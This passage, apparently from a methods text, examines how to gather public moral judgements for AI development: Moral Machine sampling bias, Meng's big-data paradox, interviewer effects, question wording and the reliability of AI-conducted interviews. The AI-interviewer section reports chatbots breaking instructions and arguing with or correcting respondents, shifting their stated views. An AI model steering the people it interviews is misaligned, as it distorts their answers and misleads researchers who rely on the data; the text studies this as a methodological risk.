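The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters.

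Because the scores are relative, a country's low score for sparing the young does not mean that its people would rather spare the old. Estimates from the smallest national samples are also imprecise. If 101 respondents each completed one session, they would make about 200 choices about age, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.06 for the age effect. Some of these countries might have fallen into a different cluster with different respondents.

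The researchers then compared the results with a measure of cultural distance from the United States based on the World Values Survey. Across 72 countries, the rank correlation between this distance and the difference in Moral Machine preferences was 0.49. A rank correlation reflects the order of the countries, not the exact distances. Its square is about 0.24, so cultural distance accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the ranking.

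The preference for executives over homeless people was stronger in countries with more economic inequality (a correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries).

### Testing the defence of a volunteer sample

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their participants selected themselves, and they warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. But they defend the method, arguing that it would be extremely difficult to recruit nationally representative samples in hundreds of countries and nearly impossible to test nine factors in every one. They also regard it as a good sign that the clusters resemble known cultural groups and that economic measures predict the answers. They suggest that their visitors resemble the internet-connected, technically minded people who are likely to adopt driverless cars first.

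Difficulty is a convincing reason not to survey random samples in 200 countries, but a weaker reason not to do so in one. If 1,000 randomly chosen people in a single country each completed one session, they would make 2,000 choices about age, giving a standard error of about 0.02. That is precise enough to measure an effect of 0.49. A few such surveys would have shown how far volunteers differ from the rest of their country's population, and the website could still have supplied the worldwide comparison.

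The agreement with known cultural patterns is evidence that visitors answered seriously, since random or joking answers would be unlikely to have matched the World Values Survey. But it is much stronger evidence for the differences between countries than for the percentages within each country.

Suppose that 60% of people in country A and 50% in country B would spare the young, but that the share among the website's visitors is 15 points higher in both countries. The website would record 75% and 65%, which preserves the ten-point difference between the countries but overstates both levels. If the website had exaggerated the preference for the young by the same amount in all 72 countries, the correlation with cultural distance would still have been 0.49, so the correlation cannot show that any of the levels are correct.

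The differences between countries are reliable only if volunteers differ from their compatriots in roughly the same way everywhere, and they may not. Many Russian visitors probably came through VK and many Americans through Reddit, so part of the gap between the two countries could reflect differences between the two sites' users. People who play an online game about self-driving cars may also be a narrower group in poor countries than in rich ones, and wealthier relative to their compatriots. This could exaggerate some differences between countries and hide others.

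None of the six visitors' characteristics recorded in the optional survey changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1. Both men and women preferred to spare women, for example, although men did so less strongly. A surplus of men therefore cannot have distorted the results very much. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population, only one of the weakest effects changed direction or rank. Still, these comparisons include only people who chose to visit the Moral Machine site, and a sixty-year-old who did so may be more curious than other sixty-year-olds.

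The argument that respondents resemble early adopters replaces the general public with a narrower target population, which leaves out most pedestrians. Awad and colleagues also do not test this resemblance, and students who enjoy moral puzzles may not buy a car for years.

### How 400,000 volunteers can be worth 64 people

One might hope that a sample of millions would make up for these problems. The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how little it helps. He showed that the error of a sample average is exactly the product of three quantities:

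error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that takes part, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no question. ρ is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and saying yes. It is zero if people who would say yes are as likely to take part as people who would say no. The formula is pure algebra, so it holds however people came to take part, provided their recorded answers are true.

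To find the effective sample size, we set the square of this error equal to the average squared error of a simple random sample of n_eff people. That is about σ² / n_eff, as long as the sample is a small part of the population, so

σ² / n_eff = ρ² × ((1 − f) / f) × σ²

and therefore

n_eff = (f / (1 − f)) / ρ²

Suppose 400,000 volunteers answer the hospital-bed question in a country of 250 million people. The Moral Machine's largest national sample was close to this size, with 448,125 respondents. Then f is 0.0016, and f / (1 − f) is almost the same. If ρ is 0.005, then ρ² is 0.000025, and dividing f / (1 − f) by ρ² gives an effective sample size of about 64.

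Even a correlation of 0.005 can cause a large error. Suppose 125 million people in the country would say yes and 125 million would say no. Of every 10,000 people who would say yes, 18 take part, compared with 14 of every 10,000 who would say no. The sample then contains 225,000 yes answers and 175,000 no answers, so 56% say yes. That is six points too high, yet the usual formula gives a margin of error of less than 0.2 points. As a biased sample grows, researchers become more confident in a wrong answer, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

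The figure of 0.005 is realistic for at least one subject. Meng compared a large survey taken around the 2016 US presidential election with the actual result, and found a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a vote for Donald Trump and voting for him. The correlation is negative because his voters were slightly less likely to be recorded as such. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

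For moral judgements the correlation could be larger or smaller, and it will differ from question to question. Researchers cannot estimate it from the volunteers' answers alone, because everyone in the sample took part. Meng could calculate it because an election eventually shows the true vote. There will never be a similar count of how many people would give the bed to the younger patient, so the best available check is to ask a probability sample the same question.

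In Meng's formula, a bigger population makes a volunteer sample worse if ρ stays the same, but he describes how ρ behaves as populations grow as an open problem. In the example, the error comes from the ratio of 18 to 14. If that ratio held, 56% of volunteers would still say yes in a country of 25 million, or if the site attracted ten times as many visitors. More volunteers help only if the new ones are less skewed than the old.

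This ratio also gives a rough way to judge the Moral Machine's levels of preference. Visitors spared the younger group about 2.9 times as often as the older one. If the public were evenly split, people inclined to spare the young would have to be about 2.9 times as likely to visit the site as people inclined to spare the old, which seems implausible. Visitors chose to stay on course 53% of the time. An evenly split public could produce that result if people who preferred staying on course were only 1.13 times as likely to visit, which is a smaller ratio than 18 to 14. The website is therefore fairly good evidence that most people would choose to spare the young in these dilemmas, but poor evidence of exactly how many would. It is almost no evidence of whether the public wants cars to stay on course.

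### What small interview studies can find

Some researchers have instead interviewed a few dozen people at length. Elger (2025) argues in *Interviews on AV ethics with Swiss and international experts* that large surveys about self-driving cars often capture unreasoned intuitions and overlook the people who design the cars' decision rules.

Her team interviewed 46 such experts, and Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) report the results in *All things equal*. They recruited 24 people in Switzerland and 22 elsewhere. After three pilot interviews, they used purposive sampling (choosing people for their relevant experience) and snowball recruitment. Thirty-three of the experts had worked directly on developing self-driving vehicles, ten had more general experience in AI, automation or traffic control, and three worked for regulators. Most came from Western countries, and the few from elsewhere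 worked in the West.

The experts considered two cases. In one, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which must either crash into it and kill the occupant or swerve and kill a pedestrian on the pavement.

Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives at stake, as many Moral Machine visitors would, but some of their reasons were not options on any website. One thought that a car should steer towards a single person rather than a group because a group's movements are harder to predict. Several argued that the occupant had accepted the risk by getting into the car, whereas the pedestrian had not. A developer who saw only that most people prefer to save more lives would not know that some were thinking about prediction errors.

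The study's figure of 17 out of 46 (37%) cannot be used to estimate what share of experts in the field care about numbers. Even a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and no meaningful margin can be calculated here because nobody knows what chance any expert had of being interviewed. The follow-up questions also varied from person to person, so an expert who never mentioned traffic rules may not have been prompted to think about them. Milford and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether experts consider numbers more important than rules.

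Schlicht and Räker (2023), in *A context-specific analysis of ethical principles relevant for AI-assisted decision-making*, interviewed nurses and residents in German long-term care, whom they recruited by telephoning and emailing care facilities. They analysed interviews with 15 nurses and 13 residents, and excluded interviews with two other residents whose statements they could not understand well enough to use. Each participant considered questions such as whether a nurse should carry out a care task against a resident's wishes, both with and without advice from an AI system.

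In the interviews, some participants thought fairness meant giving every resident equal time, while others thought it meant giving more time to those with greater needs. A yes-or-no question could easily have hidden this disagreement. An AI system that helps schedule care would have to follow one of these ideas or find a compromise, and 28 interviews cannot show which is more popular.

The recruitment also left gaps. Eight of the 15 nurses were in management, so the study included fewer staff who did not run a team. Residents had to be free of cognitive and communicative impairments. That rule had good practical and ethical reasons, but it excluded people whose wishes nurses may find hardest to interpret. Several participants discussed how to respect the autonomy of such residents, but the study did not include those residents' own views.

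A small sample can work well for discovering that a reason exists. If a share q of a population would give a certain reason, the chance that it comes up at least once in n randomly chosen interviews is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The table shows this chance for 15 interviews (the number of nurses) and 46 interviews (the number of experts).

| Share of people who would give the reason | Chance of hearing it in 15 interviews | Chance of hearing it in 46 interviews |
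|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 79% | 99% |
| 5% | 54% | 91% |
| 2% | 26% | 61% |

These figures are optimistic for both studies because neither used a random sample. If a reason is common only among people outside the recruiters' networks, interviewing more people within those networks may never uncover it.

Interviewers often stop when they reach saturation, which Milford and colleagues define as the point when no significant new findings emerge and there is enough material for robust conclusions. They kept interviewing until they judged that both the Swiss and the international group had reached saturation, then held two more interviews in each to confirm it.

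Two interviews are a weak check, because even if one in five people held a reason that had not yet come up, there would be a 64% chance that neither interviewee mentioned it. The earlier interviews are also evidence, so the overall case for saturation is stronger. But it shows only that more people recruited in the same way, and asked similar questions, would probably add little. A regulator in India or a nurse on night shifts might still have something new to say, and saturation gives no information about how common each reason is.

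To learn that, a project could survey a probability sample, using the reasons from its interviews as answer options. For example, the nurses' and residents' two ideas of fairness could be options in a single question.

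## Interviewing people without steering their answers

Even if a project recruits the right people, its interviewers can distort their answers. An interviewer effect is a change in answers caused by who asks the questions or how they ask them, and it can arise at almost any point in a conversation about the hospital bed.

Some respondents may not want to tell a seventy-five-year-old interviewer that a younger patient should get a hospital bed instead of an older one. Her tone can matter too. If the question says that the older patient arrived first, stressing the word "first" makes that patient's claim sound stronger. Asking "Are you sure?" only after a yes can also skew the results. If 70% of people say yes at first and one in ten of them backs down, the survey will record only 63%. Nodding at some answers could have a similar influence, because respondents soon notice what pleases her.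 They may also answer differently if a grandmother is listening from the next room.

Finally, the interviewer has to decide how to record each answer. "I suppose so, if the family agrees" is not clearly a yes or a no, and an interviewer who has heard yes all morning may well record it as a yes.

Many of these effects involve social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. In the hospital bed example, the direction of the bias depends partly on who is listening, because choosing the patient with more years ahead might impress one listener and appal another.

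### Shared errors and differences between interviewers

If all five interviewers in the invented survey look slightly disappointed when they hear a yes, they will all record too few yeses, by roughly the same amount. This error is a bias, like the error from sampling a single region. Comparing the interviewers with one another would not reveal it, and hiring more people who react the same way would not help.

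If one interviewer encourages a yes and another discourages it, their errors partly cancel out in the total. But people who spoke to the same interviewer will then resemble one another more than people chosen at random, so 400 answers contain less information than 400 independent ones. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of interviews per interviewer, and ρ is the similarity of answers within one interviewer's set (a different quantity from the ρ in Meng's formula). This ρ is 0 if the interviewer makes no difference and 1 if everyone who speaks to the same interviewer gives the same answer. The effective sample size is the total number of interviews divided by the design effect, and the standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

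In the invented dataset, m is 80. If ρ is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 79 × 0.02, or 2.58. The 400 interviews then give about as much precision as 155 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.3 to about 3.7 percentage points. The 95% range widens from 63–73% to about 61–75%.

A ρ of 0.02 means that differences between interviewers account for 2% of the variance in the answers. The variance of a yes-or-no answer here is 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.218. Two per cent of that is 0.0044, so the standard deviation between interviewers is 0.066. A typical interviewer would therefore get a result six or seven percentage points above or below the average interviewer's, however many people she questioned. Values of 0.01 or 0.02 are common in general surveys, but there is no well-established figure for moral dilemmas, so 0.02 is only a plausible assumption.

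Extra interviews by the same five people soon add little precision. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of interviewers divided by ρ, which here is 5 / 0.02, or 250, and even 40,000 interviews would not exceed that limit. If 20 interviewers had each questioned 20 people, the original 400 interviews would have had an effective sample size of about 290 and a standard error of 2.7 points.

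### Who is asking and who is listening

Most evidence on how an interviewer's identity affects answers comes from surveys about politics and religion. Finkel, Guterbock and Borg (1991) studied a telephone poll before Virginia's 1989 election for governor, in which a Black candidate faced a white one. White respondents were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to tell a Black interviewer than a white one that they supported the Black candidate. Blaydes and Gillum (2013) compared the answers that 1,200 women in greater Cairo gave to interviewers with and without a headscarf. Muslim women described themselves as more religious when the interviewer wore one, while Christian women tended to describe themselves as less religious.

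In both cases the interviewer's appearance was relevant to the question, and respondents tended to shift their answers towards what they probably thought she wanted to hear. We could reasonably expect a similar shift if an elderly interviewer asked about the hospital bed, but this is an inference from general survey evidence, because large experiments that vary the interviewer's race, sex or religious dress have rarely used moral dilemmas.

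Removing the interviewer can reduce this pressure. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) randomly assigned graduates of the University of Maryland to speak to an interviewer by telephone, answer a recorded voice or fill in a web form. They checked some answers, such as those about failing grades, against university records. Web respondents admitted embarrassing facts more often than those who spoke to an interviewer, and reported them more accurately. Results for the recorded voice fell in between.

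The attitudes people report also depend on the survey mode, such as telephone or web. In a 2015 experiment, *From Telephone to the Web*, Pew randomly assigned about 3,000 members of its US panel to answer by telephone or online. The two groups' answers differed by an average of 5.5 percentage points across 60 questions. On the telephone, 62% said that gay and lesbian people faced a lot of discrimination, compared with 48% online. No outside record can show which figure is closer to what people believed. Greater privacy online probably makes people more candid, but they may also think harder when an interviewer is waiting for an answer.

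Bystanders affect answers less consistently. *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) reviewed studies of people who answered with relatives present. Respondents were less likely to admit undesirable behaviour in front of a parent, but a spouse's presence made no clear difference overall, perhaps because spouses already know most of the answers.

Some direct evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem. Lee, Sul and Kim (2018) found that people were less willing to accept the sacrifice when someone was observing them. In *The strategic moral self* (2018), Rom and Conway found that people correctly predicted that rejecting the sacrifice would make them seem warmer and accepting it would make them seem more competent. Participants shifted their public answers towards whichever trait the situation favoured, but not their private answers.

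A friendly interviewer might therefore hear more objections to pushing someone off the footbridge than one who treats the dilemma as a test of reasoning. These were psychology experiments, not household surveys, so they are better evidence that an audience affects answers than of how much it would change survey results.

### The language of the interview

A project that interviews people in several countries also has to translate its questions. In back-translation, one translator puts the question into the new language, a second translates it back without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the result with the original. This catches plain mistakes, such as a missing "not".

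Back-translation can miss subtler errors. Suppose a translator renders "acceptable" with a word that usually means "permitted by the rules". A second translator might reasonably turn it back into "acceptable", so the two English versions would match. But respondents would be answering a question about rules, such as hospital policy, rather than about morality. Asking a few native speakers to explain the translated question in their own words is a better way to catch this problem.

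Even with a perfect translation, researchers must still choose which language each person reads. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave trolley problems to 725 native speakers of Spanish or English who had learned the other language, and randomly assigned the language each person read. In Footbridge, 18% of those reading in their native language said they would push the man, compared with 44% of those reading in the foreign one. In Switch, the figures were 81% and 80%.

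A general failure to understand the text would probably have affected both cases. A foreign language may instead weaken the emotional reaction to pushing someone. Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2017) tested this explanation against the alternative that people deliberate more in a foreign language. Participants using a foreign language were less inclined to reject harm but no more concerned with maximising the number of lives saved, which favoured the first explanation.

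In a meta-analysis of experiments on moral and risky choices, Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021) found evidence for a foreign-language effect. But Čavar and Tytus (2018) found no such effect among native Croatian speakers who were highly fluent in German and used it in daily life. The effect may depend more on how familiar someone is with their second language than on which language they learned first.

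This matters for any study that uses a single language across countries. OpenAI's study of its Model Spec required participants from 19 countries to read English, so some of them probably judged replies in a foreign language. If a fifth of a sample answered the Footbridge dilemma in a foreign language and the effect were as large as in Costa's experiment, support for pushing would rise by about five percentage points, which a developer could easily mistake for a cultural difference.

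### Interviews conducted by AI

AI interviewers, usually chatbots, ask set questions and then follow-ups based on each reply. They can conduct thousands of interviews at once in many languages.

The largest published project of this kind is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Nearly half lived in North America (about 23,000) or Western Europe (about 15,000), while about 2,000 lived in sub-Saharan Africa. The interviews covered people's hopes and fears for AI rather than moral dilemmas, but they show how probing can change what a study records.

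Many participants first said they wanted to be more productive. The AI interviewer then asked what that would make possible for them, and some mentioned spending more time with their families. Claude later sorted each person's wishes into a single main category. The follow-up question may have uncovered what these people cared about most, or it may have led them to think that productivity alone was an inadequate answer. To tell which, researchers would need a comparison group that was never asked the follow-up.

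The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears. Anthropic acknowledges that this order may have led people to dwell on the positive and on tensions between their hopes and fears. The company argues that the interview's structure cannot explain everything, because the link between a hope and the matching fear was much stronger on some topics than on others. That is some reassurance, but the order could affect some topics more than others.

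Anthropic (2025) earlier tested the tool on 1,250 professionals from crowdwork platforms. Its researchers included their hypotheses about each group in the AI's instructions. A human interviewer who knows the hypothesis may unintentionally ask questions that lead towards it, and an AI model could do the same. Participants also knew that an AI was asking about their use of AI, which the company lists as a possible influence on their answers. As in the Virginia poll, the interviewer had an obvious connection with the subject.

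Of these professionals, 65% said AI mainly collaborated with them in their work, and 35% said it mainly performed tasks for them. A separate analysis of Claude conversations found a more even split, with 47% of tasks collaborative and 49% automated. The two studies covered different people, so the gap does not prove that participants skewed their answers. Nearly 98% rated their satisfaction with the interview 5 or higher out of 7, but people can be satisfied with an interview that influences their answers.

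Any steering could feed back into the models. Anthropic says that insights from the interviews help shape how it builds Claude, and its privacy notice allows it to use the December 2025 responses to improve its models.

*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) better tests whether AI interviewers change opinions. It randomly divided 2,243 US adults into five groups and asked them about tariffs and about letting undocumented immigrants stay legally if they met certain conditions. Some people only chose from fixed answers. Others also had to explain their views, either in response to one written question or in a conversation with an AI interviewer before or after choosing. A fifth group had the conversation without any fixed answers during the interview.

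The AI interviewer drew more than twice as many words as the written question, and respondents gave on average 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. But people who spoke to it before choosing an answer were more favourable to letting immigrants stay, by about a third of a step on a seven-step scale, though there was no such shift on tariffs. The conversation group also saw a sentence asking them to summarise their views now that they had thought the issue through, so the AI's questions may not have caused the whole shift.

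Every group except the conversation-only group answered the fixed questions twice, the second time near the end of the survey. People who talked to the AI after their first answer were more likely to change it than people who never had to explain themselves, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. Their views also moved slightly towards the extremes. On immigration the average movement was 0.064 of a step, equivalent to about one person in 16 moving one step outwards.

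Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), a summary for the public, attributes this polarisation to the AI interview. But the simple written question also produced a movement of 0.057 on immigration, although that estimate was not clearly different from zero. Most of the effect may therefore come from having to give reasons, whether or not an AI asks for them.

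Some developers may want a reference dataset to contain people's first reactions, while others may prefer judgements that people have had to defend. Austin and colleagues point out that researchers have no clear way to tell which is the "true" attitude. A project should at least choose one kind of answer and collect it from everybody in the same way.

The AI interviewer broke its instructions in about half of the conversations, almost always by asking two questions at once. Double questions are clumsy, but they matter less than arguing with respondents. An AI model that screened the transcripts flagged corrections in about 6% of interviews and disagreement with the respondent's views in about 5%. When the researchers looked more closely, they found that in many of the supposed disagreements the interviewer had asked for examples, elaborated on positions the respondent might hold or added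 detail about the topic. Asking for examples is fairly harmless, but the other two could still suggest ideas to respondents.

People may be more open with an AI interviewer than with a human, but the evidence is mostly indirect. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites research in which people were more forthcoming on sensitive topics when no human asked the questions. It also describes a study in which chatbots that were more conversational elicited more personal information but slightly increased social desirability bias. Making a chatbot more humanlike may bring back some of the social pressure that automation removes.

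In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing topics such as crime and personal finances with an AI as with a human. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated an AI interviewer's impartiality above the midpoint of the scale. However, people who feel comfortable may still not answer candidly, and respondents may not notice a leading question.

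Studies that directly compare AI and human interviewers are still small. *AInterviewer* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned to discuss how university students seek help with either a trained human or an AI, both using text chat. The human interviewers got slightly more specific answers (an average score of 3.8 against 3.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. The topic was much less sensitive than most moral dilemmas.

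If one AI model conducts every interview, its influence is harder to detect because there are no other interviewers to compare it with. Any slant it has biases the whole sample's answers. Suppose AI models differed from one another as much as human interviewers do when ρ is 0.02. By the ceiling given earlier, 80,000 interviews by one model would be worth only 1 / 0.02, or 50, for estimating what an average model would have recorded. Nobody has established that models differ this much, but a project can measure the differences by randomly assigning respondents to several models.

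### Safeguards and what they cost

The usual first safeguard is a script. Interviewers read each question exactly as written, use the same neutral follow-ups after every answer and practise not reacting. This takes time to train and makes misunderstandings harder to correct. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which letting interviewers clarify questions reduced comprehension errors. A compromise is to script the clarifications too, so that everyone who asks whether the older patient would die without the bed hears the same reply.

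Spreading the work among more interviewers reduces the design effect, but the project has to train and supervise them all. Researchers should also assign respondents to interviewers at random. Otherwise, if an interviewer works only in a wealthy district, researchers may mistake the views of people there for the interviewer's influence. Random assignment requires more travel when interviews take place in people's homes.

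The interviewer can hand over a tablet and look away while the respondent enters the verdict. People who cannot read can listen to the question through headphones. The project then has to pay for devices and recordings, and some confused respondents will press a button without asking for help.

Researchers who also want reasons can ask for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. This prevents the interviewer's probing from influencing the first answer, but may encourage people to defend what they have just said. In the experiment by Austin and colleagues, the order changed how often people gave particular reasons. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they chose an answer first, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if the conversation came first.

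Audio recordings let a second person check whether the interviewer noted "I suppose so" as a yes. Transcribing and checking them takes time, and a visible recorder may make some people more guarded. If the interviewer instead suggests an interpretation and asks whether it is right, people may agree even when it is wrong. Barari and colleagues tested this approach in a survey experiment with 1,800 people, some of whom confirmed or rejected the category that a chatbot had chosen for their answer. When the chatbot categorised people's reasons for their view of the economy, respondents confirmed 96% of its choices, but human coders agreed with only 67% in a sample.

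Respondents know what they meant, so the coders were probably wrong in some cases. But people also tend to agree with suggestions. Respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders applied it to 10% to 40% of answers, depending on the question. A care-home resident might therefore agree when asked "So you think fairness means equal time for everyone?" even if they meant something else. An open question such as "What would be fair here?" is safer, although someone has to code the replies later.

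In multilingual studies, respondents should normally be able to answer in the language they know best. This requires translators, native speakers to test the wording, and interviewers or coders for each language. Where many people are bilingual, researchers can randomly assign some of them to each language version and measure how the answers differ, though some will then be answering in their weaker language.

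AI interviews are cheap to run but still take up respondents' time. Austin and colleagues estimated the computing cost at less than one cent per interview, compared with $3 to pay the participant. The longest version took about twice as long as the fixed questions, so paying the same hourly rate would have required a little over $6 per person. Researchers also have to check a sample of transcripts for leading questions and keep sensitive answers secure. *Can AI interview?* (2026), a randomised comparison of human and AI interviewers with 41 participants, ran a small model on local hardware instead of sending interviews to a commercial provider.

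To estimate how much steering remains after these measures, a project can randomly assign some respondents to an interviewer, human or AI, and the rest to a private form with the same question. The comparison needs a large sample. If the invented survey gave the form to 200 of its 400 respondents and divided the others among the five interviewers, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 5.5 points, assuming the same ρ of 0.02. The survey would probably detect a 15-point effect but miss a 5-point one.

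## Wording the dilemma and the answer options

A respondent who fills in a form in private still has to choose from the answers the researchers wrote. In the invented hospital-bed survey, those answers were yes and no. Someone who would rather draw lots cannot say so, and either answer will misstate her view.

A forced choice is a question that offers only the competing outcomes, with no option to treat them equally or to abstain. Every dilemma in the Moral Machine was a forced choice. In March 2020 the journal *Nature* published an exchange about how much this had affected the results.

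### The exchange over equal treatment

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that visitors to the Moral Machine website had shown preferences for unequal treatment because they had no way to ask for equal treatment. They recruited about 3,000 people online in the United States and Britain, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity, and kept the 2,352 who passed their attention checks. Each person answered eight questions about what self-driving cars should do, covering all the Moral Machine's features except humans versus pets. A randomly chosen half saw only two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

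When respondents could choose only between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. Once they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so, which means at most 2.1% can have favoured either sex. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

The two results on sex are compatible. If two groups differ only in sex and a respondent has to pick one, even a slight preference decides the answer. The 87.7% measures how many people prefer to save women, not how strongly they prefer it. In the Moral Machine, where the scenarios also varied age, numbers and other features, the preference for women was one of the weaker ones. A developer who put the forced choices into the Bradley-Terry formula would lose the distinction between how common a preference is and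 how strong it is. A reply that favoured saving women would score almost two points higher than one that favoured saving men, a much wider gap than the 0.75 points in the hospital-bed example.

"Treat equally" might have been popular simply because it didn't mention killing anyone. To test this, Bigman and Gray asked 843 Americans the same questions with a new third option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

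In another survey, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One based its decisions only on circumstances, such as the number of people at risk, while the other also used personal features such as age, sex and status. Most respondents (89.9%) chose the first car. But someone who wanted cars to spare children and objected to discrimination by status would probably have chosen it too, so the result shows little about people's views on using age alone.

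Awad, Dsouza and colleagues on the Moral Machine team responded in the same issue with *Reply to*. They pointed out that the original equality option left out the word "kill", which appeared in both of the other options, and that the same policy could be described as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They noted that the follow-up survey, which used less flattering wording than the original, drew 16 to 27 percentage points fewer equality answers on half of the questions.

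That is a large drop, although it was only about five points for sex. The wording may not explain all of it, because the sample also changed. The first survey used quota samples from two countries, and the follow-up used American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork platform. Randomly dividing one sample between the two wordings would have separated these effects.

Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors who thought age was irrelevant could have ignored it when they chose. If millions had done so, the site's data would have shown almost no effect of age. But they conceded that no visitor could say outright that age was irrelevant.

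Their main new evidence came from an unpublished part of the website. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine features, for example between a baby and an elderly person, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. In total, 585,531 visitors moved at least one slider. The final slider positions confirmed the four strong preferences, for saving humans, more lives, younger people and people crossing legally. For four weaker preferences, including those for women and for fitter people, the most common position was the middle. The sliders and dilemmas clearly conflicted only on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to equal treatment.

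The website set each slider's starting position according to the visitor's earlier choices, so someone who had mostly spared the young found the age slider already on that side. People often adjust too little from a starting value, an effect known as anchoring, and may also want to seem consistent with decisions they have just made. Awad and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who had moved each slider, between 190,862 and 581,496 of them depending on the feature. This removed visitors who had accepted the starting position without thinking, but also anyone whose slider started at the midpoint and who was happy to leave it there. People who moved a slider only a little may still have been anchored.

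Anchoring would make the slider answers agree with the dilemma answers. Their agreement on age is therefore fairly weak evidence, while their disagreement on status is stronger evidence because visitors had to move the sliders away from the starting position to produce it.

The two teams' data conflict less than their arguments do. With both methods, people mostly want cars to save more lives, and the most common view is that cars should ignore sex, fitness and status. The results differ mainly on age. Four in five people chose equal treatment when Bigman and Gray offered that option, but answers given on the sliders favoured the young. Answers about obeying the law seem to depend on the wording. A dataset that records a public preference for sparing the young should therefore also record how the researchers asked the question.

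### Order, verbs and missing facts

Question order can also change answers, even when the options stay the same. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Schuman and Presser describe an experiment in which Americans said whether a married woman who wanted no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. When this question came first, 61% said yes. When it followed a question about abortion because of a serious defect in the baby, 48% did. Not wanting more children probably seemed a weaker reason to people who had just considered a serious defect.

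Expertise does not seem to protect people from order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the order of trolley problems influenced professional philosophers at least as much as other people, even when they had time to reflect. Researchers can randomise the order for each respondent so that one sequence doesn't slant the whole dataset, but each answer still depends partly on what came before it.

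The choice of verb also affects answers, particularly when one verb describes an action and another an omission. Rugg (1941) reported that 54% of Americans thought the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, while 75% of a similar group thought it should not allow them. The two policies are the same in practice, but forbidding sounds more like an action. "Give the bed to the younger patient" and "refuse the bed to the older patient" also describe a single decision, but the second will probably get less support.

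A third influence is how certain the outcomes seem and whether the question describes them as gains or losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, 72% preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 people to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other version described the same programme as one under which 400 people would certainly die, and only 22% preferred it.

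Trolley problems present every outcome as certain, but respondents may not believe that it is. Suppose someone thinks that pushing the man off the footbridge will stop the boxcar from killing five people with probability p. Pushing him would then kill one person and save 5p on average, so if p is below 20%, it would kill more people than it saved on average. A respondent who refuses to push may care only about the number of deaths and doubt that a body can stop a boxcar.

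Respondents also fill in facts that the question leaves out. The hospital-bed question does not say what happens to the patient who is turned away. Suppose half of the respondents assume that this patient will die, and 50% of them say yes. The other half assume that another hospital will take the patient, and 80% of them say yes. The survey would report 65%, which is wrong for both situations. Adding a sentence that says what happens to the patient would solve the problem, but the answers would then apply to fewer real decisions.

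In six studies with 719 participants, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that changing how they asked for a judgement could reverse which of two actions people considered more moral (*Moral preference reversals*). This is a reason for caution when a developer combines ratings of single replies with choices between pairs.

All of these experiments compare groups, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such comparisons cannot by themselves show the full extent of a framing effect. If 60% of one group accept an action under one wording and 50% of another group accept it under a second, it may be that only 10% of people would answer differently under the second wording. But the figures would be the same if 30% would switch from yes to no and 20% from no to yes. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to give both wordings to the same people.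 They also need to know how many would have changed their answer even if the wording had stayed the same.

### The same question on another day

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six dilemmas on a seven-point scale twice, about a week apart. They changed the characters' names the second time to make the cases harder to recognise. In Footbridge, 10% of people moved from one side of the scale to the other. In two other dilemmas, 16% and 20% did so, and those reversals averaged more than three points, so they were not just small shifts around the midpoint. According to Imperfect Cognitions' *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), a blog post about the research, the researchers tested three explanations, including that such dilemmas are unusually hard, and found no evidence for any of them.

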